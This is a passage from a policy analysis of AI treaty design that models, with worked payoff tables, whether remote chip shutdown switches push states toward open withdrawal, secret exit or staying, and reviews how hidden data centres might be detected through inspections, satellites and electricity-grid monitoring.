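| 0.8 | −30 | −3.8 | Stay | 12.6 | Leave secretly |
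| 1 | −50 | −11 | Stay | 7 | Leave secretly |

With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the state leaves openly if *q* is below about 0.39, leaves secretly if *q* is between 0.39 and 0.69, and stays if *q* is higher. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the state leaves openly if *q* is below about 0.21 and secretly if *q* is higher, even if shutdown is certain.

### Why a stronger threat can create cheating and then suppress it

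If the chance of detection is 20 per cent and nobody would use the switch, the payoff of open withdrawal is 25 points higher than that of secret exit, because the state avoids the burden of concealment and the risk of getting caught. Each increase of 0.1 in *q* takes 10 points off the payoff of open withdrawal but only 3.6 points off that of secret exit, so open withdrawal loses its lead when *q* reaches 0.39. The threat still reduces the payoff of secret exit because the state can't replace every chip and might get caught, so a strong enough threat makes secret exit worse than staying.

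A negotiator could easily misread the middle of this range. At *q* = 0.6, the state would be replacing its chips while remaining a member and giving no notice of withdrawal. It would lose 10 points by withdrawing openly, so anyone who compared only open withdrawal and staying would conclude that the threat was working.

Threats in the middle of the range are quite likely in practice, because members may hesitate to accept the losses from a shutdown or be unable to agree on one. Making the threat stronger would help only if members could make it strong enough that secret exit was no longer worthwhile. On these numbers, no threat can keep the state in if the chance of detection is below about 14 per cent. The problem disappears once the chance of detection reaches 25 per cent. The state then leaves openly when *q* is below 0.5 and stays when it is above.

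The share of chips that the state can replace matters almost as much. With detection at 20 per cent, secret exit is never the best choice if the state can replace less than 62.5 per cent of its chips. A country that imports all its chips would struggle to replace that many, but one with its own factories might manage it. The draft treaty's limits on chipmaking equipment would also reduce the share a state could replace before it left.

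The gain from leaving may also rise above 50. With detection at 20 per cent, if the gain passes about 64, a state does better by leaving secretly than by staying, even if a shutdown is certain. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises a similar concern about assets held by a third party, because a sum that is very large today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. A threat that keeps a state in the treaty when it signs could fail a few years later, even if the chips and the treaty stay the same.

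A state that cheats can also face a growing risk of detection, because replacing thousands of chips might take years. A 7 per cent chance of detection each year adds up to about 20 per cent over three years. A government could replace its chips faster, but it would probably leave more evidence.

The model also assumes that the other members are as likely to disable a state's chips if it gives notice as if they catch it cheating. Separate rules for notice and breach would change this.

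### A member that has freed its own chips

A secret exit is more dangerous in the rule-update design, where one missing signature can stop everyone's chips. Suppose updates last three months and one signatory has secretly freed its own chips by 1 March. If it then refuses to sign the next update, everyone else's chips could lock down by the end of May while its own keep running.

The state would not need to withdraw, because its signature matters only while it remains a signatory. It could also use its veto more quietly, to block changes to rules that still bind other states' chips but no longer bind its own. Aarne and Petrie fear that this could concentrate power in one state and push others into drastic action. Even the possibility might lead important states to reject such an agreement.

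In the worked example, a state that left the treaty undetected would also gain the power to disable rivals' chips. If that power were valued at more than about 14 points, secret exit would be worthwhile with a 20 per cent chance of detection, even if the state was certain to face a shutdown of its own remaining chips. Above about 31 points, the state would prefer secret exit to open withdrawal even with no threat of a shutdown.

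Letting a single signatory extend the existing rules would prevent such a lockdown, but it would create another way to cheat. If new evidence of danger persuaded all the signatories to approve stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but the government could claim that the missing ones had been lost in transit.

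Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signatory's key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs, which might stop a state from secretly approving two conflicting sets of rules. They leave the details to future research. Chips with expired rules could also fall back to a basic set that still permits small computations and perhaps approved AI models. A refusal to sign would then do less damage, but Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

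### Would most states simply stay?

A supporter of the threat could reply that most states will neither leave nor cheat. Members of the proposed superintelligence agreement could make and own AI chips without provoking a protective response from other members. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI*, a commentary on the draft's rules on chip production, describes this as an incentive to join. A government that likes this bargain, or has no realistic way to replace its chips, would probably stay.

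The model supports part of this reply. With *q* at 0.6 and detection at 20 per cent, a state stays if its gain from leaving is less than about 46. Without the threat, it would have left for any positive gain, so the switch keeps some members in. But a state whose gain is between about 46 and 117 leaves secretly, and only a state with a larger gain still leaves openly.

The threat therefore works best on states with little to gain from leaving. If the gain is largest for countries with advanced AI companies and their own chip factories, these are the countries the threat is most likely to push into secrecy. One secret exit by such a country could do more harm than several open withdrawals by countries that couldn't build advanced AI on their own. In response to the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI argues that its agreement would make large covert projects hard. If this is right,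 *d* is high enough for the threat to work as its supporters intend.

### Would a duty to surrender chips have the same effect?

Another objection is that a treaty can punish open withdrawal without a remote shutdown switch. Under the surrender rule that Scher and colleagues propose, open withdrawal would be worth less than staying, whatever the chance of a shutdown.

This objection is largely correct. If every departing state obeyed the surrender rule, a government that wanted to race would have no reason to leave openly, even without a switch. It would choose between staying and cheating, and a switch would only make cheating less attractive. In the worked example, with detection at 20 per cent, the value of secret exit would fall from 25 with no switch to −11 with certain shutdown. A switch might therefore improve an agreement of this kind.

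Some cheats could even keep AI hardware that a state withdrawing lawfully would have to give up under the surrender rule. Under Article XI of the draft, the Executive Council may require a violator to give up its AI hardware, but it may instead choose extra monitoring or a call for sanctions. The violator does face a greater risk of sabotage or military attack, so the overall penalty for cheating could still be heavier.

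A state might give notice and then refuse to surrender its chips, but the other members would at least have received a warning. If they could disable the chips remotely on the day it gave notice, the state would lose its chance to stall and have more reason to prepare in secret beforehand. Remote shutdown discourages open withdrawal most in agreements like the one Finke proposes, which otherwise let a state give notice and leave with its chips.

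### Insurance against an unprovoked shutdown

In the model, staying has a value of zero, which leaves out the risk that a loyal member loses its chips. A member that doesn't want to leave may still fear that the others will disable its chips, either by mistake or to win an unrelated dispute. It could then start preparing in secret while intending to remain a member.

Some of the danger has nothing to do with the treaty. Petrie points out that an attacker who destroyed every key used to sign licences would permanently disable the chips. Cutting the connection between the chips and the licensing authority would also stop them once their licences ran out. He recommends encrypted backups of the keys in several places, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device. These precautions would help with accidents and sabotage, but not with a licensing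 authority that deliberately refused to sign.

That possibility already worries people who write about American chips, and perhaps those who buy them. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warned that built-in switches would make users at home and abroad fear that the US government could shut down their computing clusters unilaterally. It added that American policymakers would be outraged if foreign governments tried the same with products used in the United States. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* calls such a system an enormous transfer of power to one country. But that power would last only as long as American companies dominated AI chip design, and China is already working on alternatives.

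Both wrote about a switch under American control. Sharing control among several states would reduce the fear, but it might not reassure a member surrounded by rivals.

The worked example can be extended to cover this fear. Let *u* be the chance that the others disable a loyal member's chips during its membership. Secretly replacing some of them is worthwhile if

(1 − *d*)*fuL* > *dP* + *K*.

This state doesn't want to leave, so the gain from leaving no longer enters the calculation. With the same assumed numbers, it prepares if it thinks the chance of an unprovoked shutdown is above about 23 per cent when the chance of detection is 20 per cent, or above about 14 per cent when the chance of detection is 10 per cent. A 14 per cent chance over ten years is roughly 1.5 per cent a year. Close allies would probably think that estimate too high, but the United States and China might not.

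If inspectors found the hidden chips, they would have little way of telling whether the state meant them as insurance or was preparing for a race. The other members might respond by disabling its remaining chips, the very shutdown it had feared. If nobody found them, the state would have less reason to stay in the treaty. If shutdown were certain, it would need a gain of more than 100 to leave with no replacements, but only more than 20 with 80 per cent of its chips replaced, and it could then give its full twelve months' notice.

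## The case for limiting the switch so that open withdrawal stays safe

Members that hide chips, whether as insurance or before leaving the treaty, do so because other members could shut down their computing power. Some designs would therefore let members monitor one another's chips but not disable them, or disable them only in narrow circumstances. A government could then announce its withdrawal without risking the shutdown of its data centres that day. But a state that can leave safely has less reason to stay, so limiting the switch usually weakens deterrence somewhat.

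### Agreements that rely on monitoring alone

The simplest limit is to leave the switch out. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, states would add flexHEG processors to a large share of their data centre chips and use them only to prove what the chips had been doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes one method, in which the processors issue a receipt for every job and the operator shows that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity, so none is left for a hidden training run. If a state broke the rules or stopped providing proof, the others would have to retaliate by other means, most likely by abandoning the limits.

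Nuclear inspections already work without a switch. The International Atomic Energy Agency operates with the consent of the states it inspects and, as Ansari notes, cannot disable a nuclear facility remotely. Ansari also argues that safeguards on chips don't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. That standard suits monitoring better than a switch, because evidence of tampering does not stop the chip from running.

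Members could still agree to stop some chips in an emergency, but their owner would shut them down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an operator could unplug particular chips or servers while the rest of the data centre kept running, and that cameras or inspectors could confirm that they were unplugged.

Under such an agreement, the state that sent its letter on 1 March could run its chips within the limits for the whole notice period. A loyal member would not need hidden chips as insurance, since nobody could order a shutdown. Monitoring would also be harder to abuse than a switch. Aarne and Petrie point out that the owner would always know what it was proving and could refuse an unlawful demand.

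### How locked chips lengthen a cheater's lead

Aarne and Petrie expect monitoring to be more stable than ruleset agreements in most cases, because rivals whose chips are still locked cannot respond at once to a cheater.

Suppose a state secretly begins forbidden training on 1 March and its rival finds out on 1 May. If the agreement relies on monitoring, the rival can start the same training at once and is about two months behind. If the chips enforce the rules, the cheater has already found a way round them, but the rival still has to unlock its own chips. If that takes six months, the rival is eight months behind. It could ask the other members to lift the rules, but the cheater can block this if every member has to sign.

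### A model of when cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie support this comparison with the two-player model from the previous section, in which *U*(*W*) is the value of winning the race, *P*(doom) is the chance of catastrophe and *P*(*W*|*D*) is the first cheater's chance of winning. Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0, so the side that did not cheat first has an expected payoff of *U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × (1 − *P*(*W*|*D*)).

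The agreement is stable if the first cheater expects less than the 1 it would get by complying. Solving for the risk of catastrophe gives

*P*(doom) > 1 − 1 / (*U*(*W*) × *P*(*W*|*D*)).

If detection is fast, *P*(*W*|*D*) should be close to 0.5, because neither side gets much of a head start.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to sustain cooperation if winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo and the first cheater has a 75 per cent chance of winning. With those figures, however, cheating would still be slightly better than cooperating, because the cheater's expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125 times the status quo. The risk would have to be above 11.1 per cent to make cheating worse. At a 10 per cent risk, the highest chance of winning that sustains cooperation is the 74 per cent given earlier, so the 75 is probably rounded, and the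 inputs are far too rough for the difference to matter.

The appendix contains a more serious error, stating that cooperation is stable, however large the head start, if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/*U*(*W*). The correct threshold is 1 − 1/*U*(*W*), which follows from setting the cheater's chance of winning to 1. The two formulas agree only when winning is worth exactly 2. Above that value, the printed threshold is too low and makes agreements look safer than they are. If winning is worth 4, for example, the printed threshold is 25 per cent, but the correct one is 75 per cent.

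This table shows the chance of catastrophe above which neither side would cheat:

| Value of winning | Cheater wins 60% of the time | Cheater wins 75% of the time | Cheater wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 44% | 56% | 63% |

Two governments that valued winning 1.5 times as much as keeping an agreement would keep it even if they saw no risk of catastrophe, provided a cheater had only a 60 per cent chance of winning. If locks raised that chance to 90 per cent, the governments would keep the agreement only if they saw at least a 26 per cent risk of catastrophe.

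The value of winning matters even more, and it is the hardest input to estimate. Aarne and Petrie reason that a government would put it between 2 and 10 if it valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 if it were content with its present position. They settle on 1.5 or less. For the risk of catastrophe, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. However, the model depends on the risk that governments perceive, which may differ from the researchers' estimates.

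Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also understates the appeal of cheating. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, if losing were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the highest chance of winning that a cheater could safely be allowed would fall from 74 to 70 per cent.

The risk may also differ between the two kinds of agreement, because the collapse of a monitoring agreement could lead to a faster and possibly more dangerous race. If both governments understood this, they would have more reason not to cheat. Doubling the risk from 10 to 20 per cent would raise the safe limit from 74 to 83 per cent. But if the agreement collapsed anyway, everyone would face the more dangerous race.

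### When monitoring would be too slow

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for violations that could succeed before anyone responded. If a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules at scale for a short time, monitoring alone would be unstable and dangerous, and chips that enforced the rules would be safer. But near-real-time monitoring might leave the state only hours to act, and in April 2025 they did not find it particularly plausible that a state could gain such an advantage that quickly.

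The training figures from the draft superintelligence treaty partly support them. A run a hundred times above the draft's limit would take a large data centre twelve days, so a rival that noticed on the first day could start its own run long before the cheater finished. This reasoning is weaker if the danger comes from using an existing model, because a state could redirect its chips to running that model for a forbidden purpose without training anything first.

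### Locks that a state puts on its own chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a compromise called binding commitments. A state would lock its chips to an agreed set of rules for a fixed period, during which even that state could not remove the rules. Others could use the chips to verify that the lock was in place. Each state would commit only if the others did, and all would promise to renew well before the locks expired.

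Suppose the locks last twelve months and members renew them every six. If a state fails to renew on 1 March, the others learn that it may be leaving, but its chips stay bound by the rules until 1 September. The chips would enforce a six-month notice period, and nobody outside the state would hold a key that could disable them.

The chips cannot easily enforce the promise to renew. Under the proposal, states would take turns locking part of their stock, so that no state has to commit its whole stock first. A secret cheater would also keep some of the advantage it has under a ruleset agreement. If it broke its own locks just after everyone had renewed, its rivals might have to wait almost a year for theirs to expire. Shorter commitments would reduce this wait, but they would also give other states less warning when one left openly.

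### What exit should cost

Trade agreements raise a similar problem. They often let a government suspend an obligation for a time if it accepts some penalty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models how large that penalty should be.

In their model, two governments have agreed to keep trade barriers low, but the pressure each faces from domestic firms varies unpredictably. In every period, a government can comply, raise its barriers and pay an agreed penalty, or raise them without paying. If it pays, the other government tolerates the lapse and cooperation resumes, but if it raises barriers without paying, cooperation ends permanently.

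When pressure is weak, the government would gain less from raising barriers than it would lose from the penalty, so it complies. When pressure is strong, it accepts the penalty and escapes the agreement temporarily. If the penalty is very low, governments escape constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure would rather break the agreement for good than accept the penalty. The penalty should therefore be high enough to discourage casual escapes but smaller than what a government would lose by defecting.

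Nobody has to force a government to pay, because paying preserves its reputation for later cooperation. The international institution only confirms that it has paid. This openness is useful because governments know more about their own political pressures than outsiders do. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) also accounts for this difference in knowledge.

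The trade record fits the prediction that governments avoid an official route when it is burdensome. Governments used GATT's escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, while Rosendorff and Milner count more than 2,000 uses since 1970 of its antidumping clause, which did not require compensation. Negotiators eventually responded by banning the "voluntary" export limits that governments had used to avoid the escape clause, and by removing the right to retaliate during the first three years of its use. This is a close precedent for making open withdrawal easier and secret exit harder, though the reform does not prove that governments changed their behaviour.

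Helfer adds a complication from research by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc. As compensation and retaliation fell out of use, governments had to show that they met specific conditions. Other governments could challenge them before a dispute body, as they did when the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002. An AI agreement could similarly require a departing state to defend its reasons. This would be stricter than the usual arms control withdrawal clause, which lets the state judge for itself.

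The comparison with trade has a serious limit. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments accept a penalty for temporary escape because they want to go on cooperating, but a state that leaves an AI agreement in order to race may never want to return. Rosendorff and Milner also observe that arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal but not temporary escape, and suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures in arms control. An AI agreement might produce pressures more like those in trade, because it would restrict large companies and their customers. Even so, temporary escape would be riskier than in trade, because a government can't undo the training of a dangerous model as easily as it can lower a tariff again.

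### A switch that members may use only after a breach

Members could keep a switch but promise not to use it against a state during its notice period. Without exceptions, this promise would let a state give notice, move its chips to a secret site and remain immune from shutdown for a year. A better rule would allow a shutdown only after a finding of breach, whether or not the state had given notice. The 1 March letter giving notice would not count as a breach, but moving chips to a secret site in May would.

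The worked example from the previous section can test this rule. Suppose there is no chance of a shutdown when a state gives notice, but an 80 per cent chance if the others catch it cheating. With detection at 20 per cent, secret exit is worth

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × (0.8 × 100 + 50) − 5 = 9.

With detection at 10 per cent, it is worth 27. Open withdrawal is worth 50 in both cases.

| Rule | Open withdrawal | Secret exit, *d* = 0.2 | Best choice, *d* = 0.2 | Secret exit, *d* = 0.1 | Best choice, *d* = 0.1 |
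|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 50 | 25 | Leave openly | 35 | Leave openly |
| 80% chance of shutdown after notice or breach | −30 | −3.8 | Stay | 12.6 | Leave secretly |
| 80% chance of shutdown after breach only | 50 | 9 | Leave openly | 27 | Leave openly |

If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the rule does what its supporters want, because a state that would have cheated now leaves openly. But at 20 per cent, the rule causes a state to leave that the unrestricted threat of shutdown had kept in the treaty. Any state with something to gain from leaving would now do so. Helfer describes another problem with easy exit, which is that states willing to cooperate invest less in compliance if they fear their partners may quit.

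A switch limited to breaches still discourages cheating more than monitoring alone does. It widens the advantage of open withdrawal over secret exit from 25 points to 41 if the chance of detection is 20 per cent, and from 15 to 23 if it is 10 per cent. But members have to accept the delays that locked chips can cause and the risk of a false accusation.

The rule's effect also depends on who decides whether a state has violated the treaty. If the accused state has a veto, as the United States and China might under the draft treaty, it can block the others from disabling its chips. If a simple majority of rivals decides, they might find a pretext to disable a state's chips as soon as it gives notice of withdrawal. A technical body could reduce this danger by looking for a few observable violations, such as missing chips or expelled inspectors, and publishing its evidence. But a careful investigation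 would take time, and a cheater could keep training until the investigation ended.

### Charging for withdrawal without encouraging secrecy

Members could recover some of the lost deterrence by placing a moderate burden, financial or otherwise, on states that withdraw openly. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016), which models withdrawal from political unions such as the European Union, includes both penalties and notice periods among the possible conditions of exit. An AI agreement might require a departing state to forfeit a deposit or lose access to shared technology.

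In the worked example, suppose that a state pays this charge only if it leaves openly. The highest charge that never makes secrecy the best choice is

(*d*(*qL* + *P*) + *K*) / (1 − *d*),

where *q* is now the chance of a shutdown after detected cheating. This is also the gain at which secret exit becomes better than staying. At this charge, states with a smaller gain stay, and states with a larger gain leave openly.

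With a switch limited to breaches, the highest safe penalty for leaving is about 39 points when the chance of detection is 20 per cent, and 20 points when it is 10 per cent. Without a switch, the figures would be about 19 and 11, so the limited switch roughly doubles the penalty the agreement can safely impose.

If secret cheating has a 20 per cent chance of being detected, an unrestricted switch with an 80 per cent chance of use would keep states in the treaty if they would gain less than about 55 from leaving, but those with gains between about 55 and 181 would leave secretly. The restricted switch with a charge of 39 would keep in only states with gains up to 39, and all the others would leave openly. Members would lose the states with gains between 39 and about 55, but they would be warned by the departure of those that would otherwise have cheated. Whether this is a good exchange depends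 on how much earlier the warning would come than inspectors would discover the cheating.

The draft treaty's surrender rule would take nearly all of a departing state's AI hardware, which is far above a safe charge on these numbers. Better detection would make a high charge safer. With detection at 25 per cent, the highest safe charge would reach 50, enough to keep the state from the example in the treaty.

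Members could also raise the safe charge by punishing cheating more heavily. If the chance of detection were 20 per cent, raising the safe charge to 50 would require increasing the penalty for cheating from 50 points to 95. If the chance were 10 per cent, the penalty would have to be 320 points, and few governments would believe a threat that large.

Negotiators would also have to decide how precisely to state the penalty. Brewster (2013), in *Pricing Compliance*, argues that specific remedies can put a price on a breach and so make an obligation easier to break. The charge for open withdrawal is meant to set a known price, but if the penalty for secret exit were also fixed, a rich government might budget for it. The treaty could instead set a minimum penalty and let members impose more, though that discretion might revive the fear of abuse.

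A very heavy penalty could also make it harder to repair the agreement after a small violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating might rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. The state would have little reason to accept them if it had already lost everything the agreement offered.

### Guaranteeing some computing power

Another way to limit the switch is to let chips that lose their licence fall back to the basic rules mentioned earlier, so that using the switch does less damage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls these rules a baseline ruleset and compares them to a "bill of rights" that nobody could take away.

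The baseline might permit any work on a small cluster if the chips could confirm that the cluster's outside connections were too slow for it to work as part of a larger one. It might also permit jobs that authorities had signed as safe, such as running an approved model with its safeguards. Most chips that served ordinary users could then operate without a licence, and their owners would apply for one only to develop new systems.

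Suppose this minimum saved the state in the example 60 of the 100 points it would lose in a complete shutdown. Even if the other members had an 80 per cent chance of disabling its chips after it gave notice, open withdrawal would be worth 18 points. With detection at 20 per cent, secret exit would be worth about 13, so the state would leave openly. With detection at 10 per cent, secret exit would be worth 26, and the state would still cheat. The minimum would have a larger effect on loyal members. With detection at 20 per cent, they would hide chips as insurance only if they thought the chance of an unprovoked shutdown was above 59 per cent, compared with 23 per cent without the minimum.

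Mistakes in the baseline would be hard to correct, because a state could refuse to update rules that nobody could take away. A model that seemed harmless when authorities approved it might later prove dangerous. States would also need to agree on who could approve jobs, since a government that could approve its own jobs could undermine the shared rules. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a baseline would satisfy major powers, because those powers would not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

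### Letting one member prevent a shutdown

A treaty could also let any other member renew a state's licences, so a shutdown would happen only if every other member refused.

If each of four other members had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, all four would refuse about 41 per cent of the time. This is just above the 39 per cent at which the state in the worked example turns to secrecy when the chance of detection is 20 per cent. With five other members, the chance that all refuse would fall to 33 per cent. But real governments would not decide independently, so the rule would keep a state with one reliable ally safe and do almost nothing for a state facing a united bloc.

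The ally could also protect a cheater. To prevent this, the treaty could let one signature extend licences during the notice period but require a majority once inspectors had found a breach. The rule would then once again depend on what the inspectors found.

### Would members keep a promise not to use the switch?

Once a state gives notice, the other members have a strong reason to break their promise not to shut down its chips. They may fear that the departing state will soon train a dangerous model, and they can prevent this most easily while they still control its chips. Their main reason for restraint is that other states might want to leave openly in the future, which could seem remote in a crisis. A government considering withdrawal would expect the other members to face this temptation.

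The state would not need complete confidence, however. In the worked example with a switch limited to breaches and a 20 per cent chance of detection, the state still leaves openly if it thinks the chance of a shutdown when it gives notice is below about 49 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, that limit falls to about 28 per cent. An ally's government might trust a promise enough to meet these limits, but a rival's might not, especially if the members had broken the rule before.

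Members could make the promise more credible by issuing licences in advance. An owner can block a signal that tells its chips to stop, so the other members could not easily revoke a licence the chips had already received. If members renewed twelve-month licences every month, a state giving notice would always have at least eleven months of computing power left. But a state caught cheating on 1 June could also keep its chips running until the following May. Long licences would not work with Petrie's design as described, in which a chip needs a new licence after every restart.

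Licences could instead cover only some activities, such as very large training runs. The others could then refuse to license a forbidden run without stopping a country's hospitals or businesses from using AI. This would make a promise to leave ordinary services alone much easier to believe, though the chips would have to detect reliably which work needs a licence.

A software update might later add a switch even if the original agreement had none. The original plan for flexHEG included permanent limits on future rules to prevent this, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers them infeasible in early versions and says there is little guarantee that those in charge would accept such limits. It prefers to use the processors for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to have no forced updates. A state could then reject an update that added a switch, but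 it could also reject one that fixed a flaw that let it cheat.

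## Whether secret removal or replacement of chips would be noticed in time

The switch deters secret exit far better if members are likely to discover the preparations, whether they may use it at any time or only after a breach. The two sides' first disagreement is about how likely discovery is. Supporters of the threat think a large covert project would be hard to hide, while the argument against it depends on a government being able to replace most of its chips before anyone noticed.

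A state has three ways to get computing power that the other treaty members can't shut down. It could divert controlled chips from their declared sites, build up a separate stock of uncontrolled chips, or defeat the controls on chips that stay where they are. Each method leaves different evidence, and people who disagree about whether cheating would be noticed in time often have different methods in mind.

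### What each route would leave visible

If an operator diverts controlled chips, some of the chips on record will be missing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could discover this with methods adapted from nuclear inspections. Every chip would have a unique identifier and a registered location. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, and the operator would have to produce those chips. A treaty could also require sites to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them, to stop operators from claiming that a missing chip had just been shipped elsewhere.

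Detecting missing chips takes few checks. If 1,000 chips are missing from a data centre that should have 100,000, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 5,000 are missing, a sample of 59 gives the same chance. A sample of two would almost always expose a state that had removed 80 per cent of its chips, the share in the worked example.

A country that secretly builds up uncontrolled chips still has all its registered ones, so inspectors at declared sites would find nothing wrong. The evidence is in purchases, construction, electricity use and the people involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres, since these buildings need many specialised components besides chips. Satellite images and news reports could then point inspectors to suspect sites. A chip factory would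 be much harder to hide than a data centre. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 factories produce the world's AI chips, which makes the supply fairly easy to monitor.

Defeating the controls on chips left in place produces the least outside evidence, because the chips stay at their registered address. Researchers do not trust current protections to stop a state from doing this. Aarne and Petrie would not at first assume that even the tamper-proof enclosure around a flexHEG processor is perfect, so they want inspectors to examine randomly chosen devices for signs of tampering. They also suggest cameras in data centres and logs of when each device was switched off, with the owner explaining any gaps.

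### Why hidden chips are the hardest to find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding capacity that is already hidden. For each, they ask whether the available methods would still work if a violation needed fewer and fewer chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity would fail first. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one, even if a violation requires only a few, and new chips come from a small number of factories. But the smaller a hidden data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and the more ordinary buildings there are to confuse it with. Koopmanschap and Barten also reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on monitored sites than on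 finding hidden ones.

Investigators would start their search without knowing who owns many of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million such chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough to fill ten data centres of 100,000 chips each.

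A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. The facilities that Epoch had identified held only 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million chips. That is a low starting point for a treaty, but Epoch looked only for very large sites and relied on public sources. Inspectors who could demand company records should be able to locate a much larger share.

Satellites are mainly useful for detecting large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), which is roughly the power needed by 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100). A facility of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

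The 10 MW limit comes from a single study, whose classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. But the limit applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Suppose a state with 100,000 controlled chips wants 80,000 replacements that nobody else can shut down. Housing them at a single site would draw at least 80 MW, far above the satellite limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster using about 6 MW, if it already had the chips. At that size, the state would need sixteen sites. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the other states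 would have a 56 per cent chance of finding at least one that year. Dividing the chips among many sites makes each site less visible but gives investigators more chances to find one, and one discovery could lead them to the rest.

The sites may also become easier to hide. According to the same report, the amount of computation chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If this trend continued for three years, a site would need only about 1.5 MW to match the computing power of today's 6 MW cluster.

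The risk of secret removal may be greatest when a state joins the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if members track every new chip successfully, they need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. A state that leaves some chips out of its first declaration would therefore have completed part of its secret exit before other members could detect anything. Aarne and Petrie think a census could cover most existing chips, since a few multinational companies own the vast majority. But they doubt anyone could prove that a government had no secret data centre, partly because governments can press companies to falsify their records.

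### Searching for small sites through the electricity grid

Newer work suggests that investigators with good electricity data could find sites far below the satellite limit. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied sites as small as 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft superintelligence treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. It runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing, so a site with its own electricity meter would stand out.

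A site that shares a meter with a much larger business could hide its electricity use, so investigators would have to inspect buildings in person. About 130 of these small sites would need two years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit. The United States has roughly 235,000 places that use enough electricity to hide such a site. Parshall calculates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 130 within the two years. The American workplace safety regulator already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

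With the same inspections, the chance of a discovery would be only about 52 per cent after six months and 77 per cent after a year. Hurrying would not help the cheater much, because finishing in one year instead of two would require twice as many sites, so the chance of discovery over the whole run would be about the same.

Smaller violations are much harder to catch. A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 small sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ would need one or two sites. Random inspections could therefore deter a state from secretly training a very large model, but they could not enforce the treaty's limit.

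Parshall's results also depend on trustworthy electricity data, so they apply better to a private company hiding from its own government than to a cheating government, which might control the utilities that supply the readings. The study also excludes sites that generate their own power. Other treaty members could insist on installing their own meters, but a state might see sensors throughout its power grid as a security threat.

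Electricity theft in British Columbia shows how much the right instruments can improve detection. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they had some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The provincial utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent. Before then, thousands of sites had operated even though each one was losing the utility money.

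### Chips that go silent

Supporters of a shutdown system can reply that the system itself would detect missing chips. If a chip needs a new licence every day, the licensing authority knows within a day when it stops requesting one. Chips could also report their approximate location, so moving them would attract attention. If an ordinary chip were removed just after an inspection, inspectors would not know until the next one.

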